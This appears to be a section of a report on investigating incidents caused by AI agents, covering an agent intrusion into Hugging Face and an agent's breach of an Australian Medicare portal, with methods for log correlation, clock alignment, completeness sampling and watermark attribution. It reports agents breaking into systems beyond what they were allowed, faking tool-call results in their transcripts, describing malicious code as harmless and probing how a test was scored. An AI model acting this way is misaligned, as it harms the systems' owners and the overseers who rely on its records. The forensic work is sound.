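When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were or which model they used. The two companies' logs had no shared correlation identifier, so the investigators compared other values:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found in the preserved files, because its own investigation had identified them as stolen.
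- The name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The same outside storage account appeared in both investigations.

OpenAI says the matching credentials meant both companies might be investigating the same incident, and that the matching server name and storage account strengthened the connection. The caution about the credentials was sensible, because two unrelated intruders could obtain the same leaked credential, but it would be a strange coincidence for all three to match.

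Identifying the individual agents then required OpenAI's records. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That kind of search is more likely to find agents whose involvement is already obvious. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had interacted with the message board.

METR estimated from these and the board itself that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

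Evidence about an email from the document agent would be similarly split. The recipient's mail server could show that the email came from the firm's gateway, but only the firm's records could show which agent and version sent it.

### Aligning clocks

METR's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the action times and checked its method against 20 tool calls whose exact times OpenAI retrieved.

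An investigator can correct times recorded by a wrong clock by comparing events that two systems both recorded. If the gateway's times for emails are consistently 40 seconds later than the harness's, but an email takes only about a second to reach the gateway, the two clocks differ by about 39 seconds. Comparing them with a reliable time source would show which is wrong. The investigator should keep the original times alongside the corrected ones so that others can check the adjustment.

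Two timelines can disagree even when every time is in UTC. Hugging Face's timeline puts the first recovered command that the agents ran with full control of the outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's table puts the agents' first code execution in that environment at 08:30. If both entries concern the same machine, the execution OpenAI lists as first came about four and a half hours after the command Hugging Face recovered. The companies may have had different parts of the record, so "first" in an incident report is best read as "first in the surviving records".

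### Estimating what is missing

METR estimated the gaps in its transcripts much as a financial auditor tests completeness. It picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of that activity.

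With a sample of 100, an estimate near 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The test also can't measure activity that left no message on the board.

Part of the gap came from resets, which returned an agent's environment to an earlier state and deleted the latest part of its transcript. Messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board, so a message with no matching action in the transcript could show where something was missing.

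Some of the surviving entries were false. At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked by running a different command from the one shown. One transcript shows a command that should have returned "REAL", but the result was "SPOOFTEST". An honest harness wouldn't have prevented these false entries, because the agents caused them. In the *Hearsay* experiments, by contrast, a dishonest harness gave the model false results.

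All the faked calls METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Where possible, an investigator should check an important command against its effect on another system.

METR also had far more text than three people could read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. The model overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When an agent gave a malicious code change a harmless description, the model failed to make clear that this was deceptive. METR didn't catch the model lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

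### What the investigators could establish

| Finding | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion | Matching values from both companies, and the agents' transcripts | Strong |
| The agents did not change Hugging Face's published packages | The packages match their expected hashes | Strong, if the list of expected hashes is sound |
| The agents did not copy an internal database in bulk | Network logs of how much data moved | Strong for bulk copying; the agents did take small extracts |
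| No other OpenAI system ran a software image that the agents had substituted for a trusted one | OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence of use | Depends on how complete the relevant logs are |
| The agents did not rewrite their transcripts afterwards | METR found no successful attempt | METR couldn't rule it out |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | Their written reasoning and messages | Plausible, but METR relied partly on AI summaries |

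The finding about published packages is a useful model because Hugging Face could check the packages directly, without a complete log of the agents' actions. Similarly, an investigator at the firm could compare a client's file with an earlier hash to see whether the agent had changed it.

The agents' motive was harder to establish. Hugging Face inferred from their actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which also had the agents' reasoning, concluded that learning how the automatic scorer worked seemed a more important aim. Downloading a private dataset is consistent with either motive, so the actions alone couldn't show why the agents did it.

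Agreement between METR and OpenAI is weaker confirmation than agreement between fully independent sources, because METR used records that OpenAI supplied, for a period that OpenAI chose, and OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and says it noted any important redactions in its report. METR didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report. Hugging Face's platform logs are more independent, but they cover only what happened on Hugging Face's side.

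### Timing in the Australian case

In the Medicare case, the agency that ran the portal learned of the access almost three months after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates from documents tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 am Australian Eastern Standard Time on 19 June (18 June in UTC). OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August.

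OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at 2:42 am on 10 September. The agency's security staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox on the afternoon of 11 September, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

The dates usually given for the access and the email, 18 June and 10 September, come from different time zones. The dates are 84 days apart, the figure in Novaknown's headline, but the events were only about 83 days apart. Even a difference of about a day could matter to an investigator whose logs were about to expire.

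The table shows when a log entry from 19 June would have expired under different retention periods. The periods are examples, not the portal's actual settings.

| Retention period | Entry expires | Situation on that date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 19 July | OpenAI did not yet know of the access |
| 60 days | 18 August | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
| 90 days | 17 September | Services Australia had confirmed the vulnerability two days earlier |
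| Six months | 19 December | Investigators had had three months to copy the entry |

OpenAI's records were detailed enough for its email to say that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The test file supports Albanese's statement that the model wrote to the server. OpenAI's public statement in September, as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, didn't mention the test file. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* reports that the email also identified the affected web address and offered whatever supporting evidence was available.

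Public accounts give little detail about the portal's own logs. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems hadn't detected the breach. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. If the portal's logs had already expired, the government would have had to rely on the company it was investigating.

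OpenAI's finding of "no evidence" that the model read patient records has some support that doesn't depend on logs. Jose and Thomas report that the defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregated data and no individual medical histories. If so, the model couldn't have read patient records there, however incomplete the logs were. This doesn't rule out that it read them on another system it might have reached.

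Early findings in this case also needed revision. In September, the government named three sites that the agents might have contacted in addition to the portal, for a total of four. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that the agents accessed data on at least five government sites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had delayed to understand more of the facts, and that it now thought it better to notify people with partial information. A first notice could contain only the system affected, the approximate time in UTC, and a request to preserve the logs. The company could send its conclusions later.

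### How long providers' records last

OpenAI is reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). This suggests that in October 2026 it still had some test records about eleven months old. A provider may not keep customers' requests for as long as its own test records, so a customer needs to check the retention period in its contract and export the records it needs.

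A long retention period also doesn't help if the provider never wrote the record. According to a notice on OpenAI's status page, some audit log entries for its API platform, which companies use to run its models in their own software, went missing from November 2025 to 19 February 2026. One service lacked a setting after a migration. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI learned of the problem from customers.

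The missing entries covered 18 kinds of event, including the creation and deletion of access keys. OpenAI tried to rebuild as many as it could from other data, but the field showing who had made each change was lost. For some kinds of event, it could recover only the latest update to each item.

If the firm had created the document agent's access key in January 2026, a rebuilt entry might show that the key existed but not who created it. OpenAI advised customers to consult their own identity and change logs, which serve here as a second record. An investigator should label every rebuilt entry with its source and the date of reconstruction, so nobody mistakes it for an entry written at the time of the action.

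### Identifying an author from surviving text

Sometimes the only surviving record is the text the agents produced. For these cases, Nian and colleagues describe implicit execution tracing, a method that puts a hidden statistical mark in each agent's writing. It works only if the operator adds the marks before the incident.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually has several plausible choices for each one. A marking system can use a secret key for each agent to make some choices slightly more likely, which leaves a pattern in the text. Readers won't notice the pattern, but someone with the keys can test which agent's pattern best fits a passage.

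In a simplified version, the key favours half of the possible tokens at each step. An unmarked passage of 200 tokens would contain about 100 favoured ones by chance. If a passage contains 130, its distance from chance, in standard deviations, is:

(130 − 100) / √(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 4.2

That would be strong evidence of the mark. A 20-token passage with the same proportion, 13 out of 20, would be only about 1.3 standard deviations from chance, so a short email might provide very little evidence.

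Even perfect attribution would identify only who wrote the words. Policy P-7 depends on who approved the email, when, and for which recipient and attachment, none of which can be determined from the email's wording. The agent's mark also wouldn't appear in a client's document that the agent attached but didn't write.

The fourth email in the March case appeared in the gateway's log but not in the harness's. A mark in its text might suggest that the document agent had drafted it, but a colleague could have copied the draft and sent it from the shared account, so who sent it would remain undecidable.
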